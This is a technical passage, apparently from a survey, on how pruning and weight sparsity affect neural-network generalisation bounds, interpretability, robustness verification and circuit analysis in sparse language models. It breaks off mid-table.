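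Suppose a pruned network has a guaranteed error below 46% and disagrees with the original network on 2% of 10,000 new images. With 1.2 points added to the disagreement rate to allow for chance, the original network's error is below 49.2%. The bounds on the pruned network's error and on the disagreement rate each have a 5% chance of failing, so the combined confidence is 90%. If the 10,000 images had labels, measuring the original network's error on them directly would give a much lower limit.

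A guarantee for the original network may still give the wrong explanation of why it generalises. *Position* (2025) argues that a tight bound can reflect the quality of the compression method more than the cause of generalisation. Modern networks often have almost no training error, but their compressed versions may have a lot. It also reports that the complexity term in the 2022 method barely changed as the training set grew, although a good explanation should reflect how the amount of data affects the learning problem.

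### Sufficient but not necessary

A low nonzero count gives a strong guarantee only if the training error is also low and there are many training examples per bit of the network's description. At 4 bits per value, a network with ten million nonzero weights out of a billion takes about 120 million bits to describe, including the positions of the nonzero weights. That is about 100 bits for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million images, so the bound would be vacuous.

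A network can generalise well even when its guarantee is weak. The dense LeNet-300-100 has a test error of 2%, although the added term in its bound is 7. Test error can also rise as the description gets shorter, as in sparse double descent, where removing weights at first lowered test accuracy. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only an upper limit on the true error, so the error can rise while the limit falls.

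Large dense networks also generalise well, so a network doesn't need few nonzero weights to do so. It may not need a short description either. Lotfi and colleagues said in 2022 that they were not claiming that networks which compress poorly must generalise poorly. Zhou and colleagues do prove a limited link between overfitting and poor compression. On average, a training method that overfits must produce networks that take many bits to describe, because they carry information about which examples were in the training set. But a network could also take many bits to describe for harmless reasons, such as needlessly precise weights.

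All these guarantees limit the average error on inputs like the training data. Even a limit of 1% would not rule out a mistake on a particular image. Ruling that out requires a proof about what the network computes for that image.

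## Inspecting and verifying small pruned image classifiers

The iris classifiers were small enough to read in full, and a line or two of arithmetic could prove some of their properties. Even a simple image classifier has thousands of weights, but pruning might leave few enough to draw on a page. Pruning might also help a computer prove that the network classifies a particular image correctly, which a bound on the average error cannot show.

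### Drawing a whole digit classifier

In 2020, a small group of researchers tried to draw every calculation in a digit classifier. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs, giving it 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights. They trained it on MNIST for three epochs, then pruned the weights with the lottery ticket procedure but left the 74 biases alone. They drew the remaining calculation as a graph, with a node for each operation and a line for each number passed between nodes.

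| Version | Weights left | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26,432 | Over 95% |
| All layers pruned | 539 (2%) | 90.5% |
| Only the two later layers pruned | About 25,100 (95%) | 93.5% |

With 539 weights, the graph still had 963 nodes and 1,173 lines, and the group struggled to learn anything from it. Two changes helped. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so they drew its weights as a small picture, with positive weights in green and negative ones in red. Some of these pictures showed recognisable shapes, while others looked like scattered pixels. They also drew a separate graph for each output, although this hid which parts the outputs share. The later layers were still hard to follow.

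The group next left the first layer unpruned and pruned the others harder, because a picture of 784 weights takes up no more space than a picture of ten. The first layer holds 94.9% of the weights and 95% were left in total, so the two later layers can have kept at most about 150 of their 1,344. The new graphs were much easier to follow, even though the network had nearly 50 times as many nonzero weights as the previous version. However, it was less clear what the weights in each picture detected, so some of the difficulty had only moved from following the graph to interpreting the pictures.

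Several facts were easy to read from the drawings. For example, dark pixels in the middle of the image count against 0. The score for 2 is −2.39 for every image, so the network outputs 2 whenever all the other scores are lower. In a similar drawing of a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's velocity had no connections, yet the network achieved the maximum score.

One reader of the group's write-up noticed that the digit classifier works mostly by ruling digits out, and that it relies on how MNIST images are prepared. Each digit's centre of mass is at the centre of the image. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its foot reaches closer to the bottom edge than the foot of a 1 does, and dark pixels there count against 1. With cues like this, the network hardly needs to distinguish straight lines from curved ones. Test accuracy would not have revealed any of this, because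 the test images are centred in the same way.

Readers also had objections. One noted that because the method omits nothing, the drawings quickly become complicated and would not scale to larger networks. Another doubted that it would work for data other than images. A third thought that anyone who wants a readable structure should train a decision tree, and that the unpruned first layer was just an elaborate way of turning images into a few numbers.

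The group found a further limit when they pruned a convolutional network from 29,742 weights to 187. The pruned network had only 80% accuracy, and the graph for a single output still had 1,659 nodes. Because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, one nonzero weight can produce hundreds of lines in the graph.

The fully connected network also lost accuracy, as pruning every layer roughly doubled its error rate. Golubeva and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy on the same digits with a network that had no ReLUs, so the drawn networks did little or no better than a linear formula. The drawings therefore explain networks that generalise less well than their dense parent.

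### Whether pruning makes units easier to interpret

Larger networks are impractical to draw, but researchers can still ask whether pruning makes their parts easier to interpret. Pruning might help by removing unneeded weights that hide a simpler calculation, or it might hurt by forcing the smaller network to pack several concepts into one unit. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested these possibilities on ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*.

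They used a method called network dissection, which relies on images in which every pixel is labelled with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the parts of the images where the unit's output is in its top 0.5%. It then divides the area where these parts overlap with a concept by the total area the two cover. The unit counts as interpretable if the result is above 0.05. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size pass if they share about a tenth of each.

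Frankle and Bau pruned three ResNet-50 networks, removing 20% of the remaining weights at each step and rewinding the rest to their values from early in training. They then examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights were left, then gradually declined, starting at about the same point as accuracy. By this measure, pruning did not make the networks more interpretable.

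With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only a little over half of the original descriptions still applied, even though the totals had barely changed. Rewinding may explain part of this, since it lets the network learn different features.

Matching a unit to a concept doesn't show how the network uses that unit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked at whole decisions instead. Zhang pruned a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and searched for a class circuit for each of 100 classes. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that still reproduces the network's decisions about one class when every other node is fixed at its average value.

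Pruning simplified the network by one measure, because the graph of its weights split more cleanly into separate groups. The score for this rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits contained no fewer nodes. They averaged 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, in the dense network, and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the networks pruned with Zhang's main method. The pruned circuits had a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

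Zhang also gave a dense network the same extra training that the pruned ones received. Extra training changed several other measures of interpretability about as much as pruning did, so without this control, its effects could be mistaken for those of pruning. The results apply to networks that were dense first and pruned later. Training under a sparsity limit has produced smaller circuits in some language models.

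### Making only the last layer sparse

The final layer of a classifier combines the outputs of the previous layer, called features, into a score for each class. In ResNet-50, it combines 2,048 features into scores for 1,000 classes, so it has about 2 million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with a sparse one and left the rest of the network unchanged. They fitted the new weights with a penalty on their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

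With about 20 features per class, the sparse layer reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for the dense one. Wong and colleagues then restricted each layer to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, or to the remaining features.

| Final layer | All features | Ten largest | All except the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

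The ten most important features account for most of the sparse layer's accuracy. A person who studied only the top ten in the dense layer would miss a lot, because the remaining features alone are nearly as accurate as those ten.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use this information. They showed paid volunteers pictures representing five features that the network uses to recognise a class, along with their weights, but did not name the class. The volunteers had to pick which of three photographs the network scored as most likely to belong to that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

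This is direct evidence that zero weights can help people predict what a network will do. Part of the advantage, though, comes from the volunteers seeing more of the sparse network's decision. The five features they saw were about a quarter of those a sparse class score depends on, but a tiny fraction of the 2,048 behind a dense one. Making more of the decision visible is arguably the point of sparsity, but the study therefore does not show that the individual features are easier to understand.

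Sparse layers also helped to find faults. Wong and colleagues examined a language model for detecting toxic comments, which its developers had retrained to stop it treating mentions of religion or nationality as toxic. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated such words as strong evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment changed the label to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original dense layer, so the fault was also present in the dense layer, where it was harder to see.

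The method makes only the last step of the calculation readable. It does not explain the features, which ResNet-50 computes with about 23 million weights, nearly all nonzero. A picture of what activates a feature does not explain how the network computes it.

### Proving that small changes cannot alter the label

An image classifier can be verified without understanding its features. The usual aim is to prove that no change of at most e to each pixel alters the label of a given image. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), e = 0.1 lets each pixel become lighter or darker by up to 0.1.

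In a linear network, one calculation finds the worst possible change. ReLUs make this harder. For a given image and a given e, some neurons stay on whatever the change, and others stay off. A verifier can replace the ReLU of each of these stable neurons with the unchanged sum if the neuron is on, or with zero if it is off. The remaining neurons are unstable and may be on or off. If we assume a state for each unstable neuron, the network becomes linear again and a standard method can check that case.

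Each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so 12 give 4,096 and 20 give 1,048,576. Verifiers avoid checking most cases one by one by using a method called branch and bound. They calculate a limit on how far the scores can move across a group of cases, discard the group if the limit shows that the label cannot change, and otherwise split it in two. The time can still grow exponentially, and the general problem is NP-complete.

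Zero weights can make a neuron stable. Suppose each input can change by at most e = 0.1. If a dense neuron has 784 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, its sum can change by at most 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. The sum of a sparse neuron with 20 nonzero weights of 0.3 can change by at most 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6. If both sums are 1 for the original image, the dense neuron's sum can be anywhere from −2.92 to 4.92, so it is unstable. The sparse neuron's sum stays between 0.4 and 1.6, so it is always on.

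The squared weights add up to similar totals, 1.96 for the dense neuron and 1.8 for the sparse one. But the range depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 39.2 for the dense neuron and 6 for the sparse one. Concentrating the weights on a few inputs reduces this sum, but so does making all the weights smaller. A neuron with 784 weights of 0.0077 would have about the same range as the sparse one, even though none of its weights is zero.

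In later layers, the calculated ranges also become too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons compute 2 + x and 2 − x. Their sum is always 4, but a verifier that uses only their separate ranges, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, calculates a range of 3 to 5 for the sum. Methods that track how both neurons depend on x avoid this error but take more computation. When a neuron has fewer connections, the verifier adds fewer ranges, so there are fewer opportunities for such errors.

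### Separating the effect of zeros from the effect of stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how much each property speeds up verification. Their digit classifier had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. They trained it on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training, and then added four techniques one after another:

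- a penalty on the absolute values of the weights;
- pruning of all weights smaller than 0.001;
- removal of ReLUs that are almost always on or almost always off in the training images;
- a penalty on unstable neurons.

The table shows the results for e = 0.1. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proved, within 120 seconds, that the network gives the right label under every allowed change.

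| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.2% | 1,518 | 2,970 seconds | 19.0% |
| + penalty on weights | 99.0% | 505 | 22.0 seconds | 82.2% |
| + pruning of small weights | 99.0% | 503 | 11.7 seconds | 89.1% |
| + removal of ReLUs | 98.9% | 278 | 6.4 seconds | 91.6% |
| + penalty on unstable neurons | 98.7% | 101 | 0.5 seconds | 94.3% |

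The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, so its solving time is not directly comparable with the others. The penalty on weights clearly made a very large difference, but it also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons, so its effect cannot be attributed to zero weights alone.

Pruning the small weights tests the effect of zeros more cleanly, because it left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged. It roughly halved the solving time and raised verified accuracy by seven points. Zeros therefore help even when the number of possible cases stays the same, because the equations for each case have fewer terms. The last two techniques, which target the ReLUs, then made solving about 24 times faster.

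These techniques mainly made the network easier to check, not more robust. The verifier's upper limit on the share of images that could be robust fell slightly, from 96.0% in the second row to 94.4% in the last. Between the same two rows, the share of images for which the verifier ran out of time fell from nearly 14% to almost none.

On harder tasks, making more neurons stable can reduce test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with e = 8/255, the penalty on unstable neurons raised verified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3% but lowered test accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. A network in which every neuron is stable for all inputs would be linear, which limits how far stability can usefully be increased.

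### Pruning a network in order to verify it

If unstable neurons matter most, removing whole neurons should help more than removing the same share of weights. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared the two methods on digit classifiers with three hidden layers. For 20 images per network, a verifier had ten minutes either to find a change of at most 0.1 per pixel that makes the network misclassify the image or to prove that none exists. The table shows the results for their heaviest pruning, using ERAN, one of three verifiers they tried.

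| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Test accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, dense | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 of 20 |
| Smaller, weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 14 of 20 |
| Smaller, neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 20 of 20 |
| Larger, dense | 224 | 110,912 | 98.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Larger, weights pruned | 224 | 11,091 | 98.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Larger, neurons pruned | 44 | 19,256 | 96.3% | 19 of 20 |

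Removing 90% of the weights did not reduce accuracy, but it made only the smaller network verifiable. Removing neurons made both networks verifiable, although it left nearly twice as many weights. A network with fewer neurons and no zero weights is a small dense network, so in this comparison the small dense network was better for verification, but its accuracy was two to three points lower.

The result depends on the type of verifier. Guidotti and colleagues used a version of ERAN that calculates ranges without splitting cases, which is faster but can fail to prove properties that are true. With this version, verifying the smaller digit network took 0.23 seconds per image after weight pruning and 0.40 after neuron pruning, compared with 2.12 for the dense network. Sparse weights also caused numerical problems in the other two verifiers, which sometimes stopped at once or returned invalid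 numbers on heavily pruned networks. The developers of one confirmed that the sparse equations were responsible.

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a newer verifier and a larger network, with five convolutional layers. They repeatedly pruned the smallest weights and rewound the rest. They tried both adversarial training and certified training, which directly improves the ranges that a verifier calculates. These are their results for 200 CIFAR-10 images with e = 2/255.

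| Training method | Weights left | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, dense | 100% | 82.4% | 1.5% | 279 seconds |
| Adversarial, pruned | 3% | 62.2% | 23.5% | 135 seconds |
| Certified, dense | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% | 6.7 seconds |
| Certified, pruned | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 6.7 seconds |

With adversarial training, pruning made many more images verifiable but lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points. The share of images that withstood an actual attack also fell, from 68.6% to 55.4%. So the pruned network was less robust in tests, but the verifier could prove a larger share of its robustness. The share of unstable neurons fell as sparsity rose, which fits the explanation above.

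With certified training, pruning improved both kinds of accuracy. This is the more encouraging result, but the dense network was weak before pruning. Li and colleagues verified the networks from every pruning round on the same 200 images and reported the best one, which somewhat favours the pruned networks. In these tests, they did not compare the pruned networks with smaller dense networks that had the same number of nonzero weights.

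### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since those experiments. Research teams run their tools on shared sets of problems in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which had 13 tools. Some of the competition's networks are listed below.

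| Network | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

A large network can appear in the competition even if no tool solved all its problems, and some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The largest lattice networks have 67 million weights, but many of these are zero and only two inputs can vary. The vision transformers are tiny because their designers used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. These transformers label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

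One new set of problems uses six image classifiers that came from certified training, so they should be relatively easy to verify. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 5.0% of them. Larger networks can generalise better and still have weaker guarantees. For CIFAR-10 with e = 2/255, widening the network raised test accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3% and verified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

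Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Some problems are so close to the boundary that rounding errors can change the answer. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

### What a proof leaves out

A verifier needs a property stated mathematically, usually as a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. Such a property is easiest to write when the inputs have a clear meaning. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers wrote ten properties in terms of those numbers.

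Pixels are harder to use because nobody can list the ranges of 784 pixel values that make an image a 3. Researchers instead choose an image and prove something about small changes to it, but a proof for 10,000 test images doesn't cover a new image. Some competition problems try to describe more natural changes, but these are also limited. One set covers camera movements, by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, so its proofs cover only the scenes that network can generate.

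Setting weights to zero doesn't solve this problem. The digit classifier in the drawing relied on how far a digit's ink reaches from the centre of the image. Moving a digit by a few pixels changes some pixels from black to white, which is far more than e = 0.1 allows, so a usual robustness proof would not reveal this weakness. A person who noticed it in the drawing could write a property about shifted digits and give it to a verifier. Pruning can make the weakness easier to notice and the property easier to verify, but somebody still has to decide what the network should do when a digit moves.

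## A language model trained with one weight in a thousand nonzero

Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights in their language models during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then drew only the small part that each model needs for one simple task. The group that drew a digit classifier instead trained a dense network, pruned it and tried to draw everything that was left.

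### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens and scores every possible next token. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each place in the list is called a channel, and most of the models in this work had 2,048 channels. An embedding matrix first fills the list with numbers that depend only on the token. Every later layer reads some channels and adds its results to others, and a final matrix converts the last token's list into scores.

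In a feed-forward layer, each neuron reads from and writes to the channels of a single token. Attention layers move information between tokens. They consist of heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. In the simplest case, each of these is a single number. To update the last token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of every token so far. Softmax turns the products into shares, which the head uses to average the values.

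Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at an opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The quotation mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 0.94, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, which copies the mark's type to the end of the text.

A zero in any of these matrices means one part of the model has no direct connection to another. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the project, calls this guarantee the big advantage of sparse weights.

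### Training under a tightening limit

Gao and colleagues trained the model on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other language models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving the same share of nonzero entries in each matrix. The limit also applied to biases and embeddings. Every training step still calculated a gradient for all the weights, so a weight set to zero could become nonzero again, as in iterative hard thresholding.

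The models started fully dense, and the team steadily lowered the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. They left every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights to avoid neurons that never do anything. They also raised the learning rate as the number of nonzero weights fell, and kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

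A transformer with 2,048 channels and eight layers of the usual proportions has about 400 million weights, so keeping one in a thousand leaves about 400,000. However, the model kept one dense part, a table that adjusts the next-token scores according to the most recent token alone, so that the sparse weights do not have to store which tokens often follow one another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, about ten times the number of sparse weights in this example. Each entry is easy to interpret, since it only makes one token more or less likely after another.

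### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. Here are six of them.

| Task | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Single or double quotation mark | The mark that opened it |
| Close a list | One bracket or two | Whether the list is nested |
| Use a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether it was created as a set or a string |
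| Open a file | Read or write mode | The file's name |
| Continue a loop statement | `in` or a colon | Whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop |
| Loop over a list | `enumerate` or `range` | Whether the loop has two variables or one |

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one channel of a query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A circuit in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to another therefore has three nodes and two edges.

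The search gives every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the search fixes the node's output at its average over the training data, for every prompt and token. The search adjusts only these numbers, not the model's weights, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. Switching a node on or off is a step with no useful slope, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead to determine which way to move each number.

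At the end, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the model's final scores, a correction they admit may not be justified in general. They then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15, at which the right token typically has a probability of 86%. They tune the search with 256 trial runs for each combination of model and task. Their main measure of interpretability is the average number of edges in the resulting circuits.

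### Sixteen times fewer connections

The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary Python code, whatever the search's target task loss. The comparison does not match the models by nonzero count or computation, and the dense model needs far less computation.

To test whether the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, the team fixed each circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model working. Performance on the circuit's task became much worse.

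Measuring a circuit's size by its edges automatically gives sparse models some advantage. The search removes nodes, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between the nodes that remain. Ten neurons connected to ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model and might have only ten in a sparse one. For this reason, Zhang's pruned image classifiers had circuits with fewer weights but no fewer nodes. This advantage can't explain the whole difference here, because a later replication that counted nodes also found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of its tasks.

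In a model of fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights and fewer of them per neuron. The scaling laws at moderate sparsity also predict lower loss for larger, sparser models with the same number of nonzero weights.

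Longer training was less helpful. It lowered the loss on ordinary code but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues also measured interpretability by replacing every signal in a circuit with one of two fixed values. If the circuit still works, an explanation only has to describe when each signal is on, not how strong it is. The results were noisy, but at the same total size, models with more nonzero weights tended to tolerate the change better. So although sparser models had fewer connections to explain, the strength of their signals seemed to matter more.

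### How the model closes a quotation

A Python string must open and close with the same kind of quotation mark. The model produces the matching closing mark in a few steps, which OpenAI also describes in plain language.

1. The embedding records single and double opening marks in separate channels.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotations. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
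3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second one's as its value. The query is always positive, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token, as in the numerical example above.
4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It solves the task almost perfectly with everything else in the model fixed at its average.

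Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing the query with a fixed number on ordinary training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The simplification is good but not exact, since it raises the loss 18% as much as removing the head's output does.

The circuit's parts also do other things. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these. Because 41 is still few, the team think someone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. One of its nodes behaves the same way on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team picked this node as a good example, and other nodes respond to several unrelated things.

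### A bracket counter and the mistakes it predicts

In the list task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels, and an attention head combines them into one value that detects opening brackets. This head has a query close to zero and constant keys, so it attends equally to every token and averages the detector over the text. The average measures how deeply the list is nested.

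A second head turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the nesting measure as its query, and its softmax includes a fixed extra option, called an attention sink, which takes nearly all the attention unless the query is large enough. The head therefore produces a clear signal for two brackets only when the average is high.

Averaging is a poor way to count. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head responds when the detector's average is above 0.15.

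| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two brackets, wrong |

These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the real model. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment could make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and on long nested lists it output one bracket where two were needed. Both the extracted circuit and the complete model failed on long lists, and the failures varied with the strength of the channel that holds the average.

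The explanation predicted errors on inputs that the search had not used, which is better evidence for it than a low task loss. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way. But a weak model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The explanation is simpler than the circuit that the search produced, because the team removed some parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that this could hide superposition, in which a network uses the same parts to represent several unrelated concepts. As a check, they replaced one layer's contribution to the nesting measure with a rescaled copy of an earlier layer's. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely, so most of the contribution was a copy.

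A third circuit records whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The table shows how many edges connect each circuit's parts to the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Parts | Edges to the rest of the network |
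|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 4 | 41 |
| Type of a variable | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets, parts in the explanation | 6 | 283 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out | 59 | 1,217 |

The bracket counter is a simple algorithm, but its parts have 1,500 edges in total. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work.

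### What it costs

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Some of the difference comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix-multiplication units, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The faster units need numbers in regular blocks, and the zeros in a sparse matrix are scattered. Software can either use the faster units and multiply mostly by zero, or skip the zeros on the slower ones.

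Training also requires computation that skipping zeros would not remove. The limit on nonzero weights is tightened gradually, so the model is dense or nearly dense for a long time, and calculating the gradient for every weight requires multiplying two dense matrices. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they argue that even specially designed chips could not make these models as efficient as dense ones, because moving each weight separately requires extra wiring.

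Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues' long-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They do not expect to train the most capable models this way.

### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models might still help explain dense ones, even if they are too inefficient to replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between the two before each attention and feed-forward layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's channels into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

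Three extra terms in the training loss keep the models aligned. The first penalises errors in the conversion. The second penalises any difference from the dense model's normal predictions when the dense model runs up to some layer, its channels are converted, and the sparse model finishes. The third does the same in the other direction. With four attention and four feed-forward layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model computes each layer, and training covers only those with a single switch between models.

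The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that indicates whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. In one test, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string, set the sparse channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of producing a colon also rose, though less steeply.

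Both results suggest that the dense model represents these facts in a form that the bridge can reach, but they do not show that it computes them with the same circuit as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. They suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

### Does the circuit describe the model?

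An explanation is faithful if it describes what the whole model does. A circuit that still works when the rest of the model is fixed at its average may not be a faithful explanation, because the model may normally solve the task in another way.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It requires that performance not suffer when any two signals the explanation treats as equivalent are swapped, or when the nodes it leaves out take any values they have on ordinary text, not just their averages. They argue that fixing nodes at their averages is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because it can push the model into an unusual state, which should harm performance much more often than help it.

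Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on small two-layer models trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The models had the following sizes.

| Channels | Density | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100% | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. So the main result mostly held up, this time with circuit size measured in nodes.

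When searching for circuits, Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average value, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same task loss.

### Circuits that work differently from the model

Drori first changed the "he" or "she" task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This makes no sense as English, so there is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a circuit for it. The search still found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task was easier, needing about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few.

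A two-layer model with 1,024 channels has roughly 20,000 nodes, so it contains about 2³²⁰ possible circuits of 30 nodes. The task has only ten names, five male and five female, so a search over that many circuits could plausibly assemble a solution from nodes that do something else in the model. Pruning has found image classifiers even in networks with random, untrained weights.

Other tests compared a circuit with the complete model on the same prompt. The pronoun circuit kept only one attention head. This head attends mostly to the name in the complete model, but equally to every token in the circuit, because the search removed all its queries and keys. The circuit still works because the head's remaining values are large for names and very small for other tokens. A person who read only the circuit would not learn that the complete model's head attends mostly to the name.

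Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and in the complete model. One node was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the complete model. In the circuit, another recorded the gender of the first name, but in the complete model its signal at the last token did not depend on that name. A third identified questions in the circuit but not in the complete model.

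The last test used prompts outside the search set. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. All the prompts in the search had names of opposite genders, so two rules give the right answer on them.

| Rule | Leo, then Mia | Leo, then Alex |
|---|---|---|
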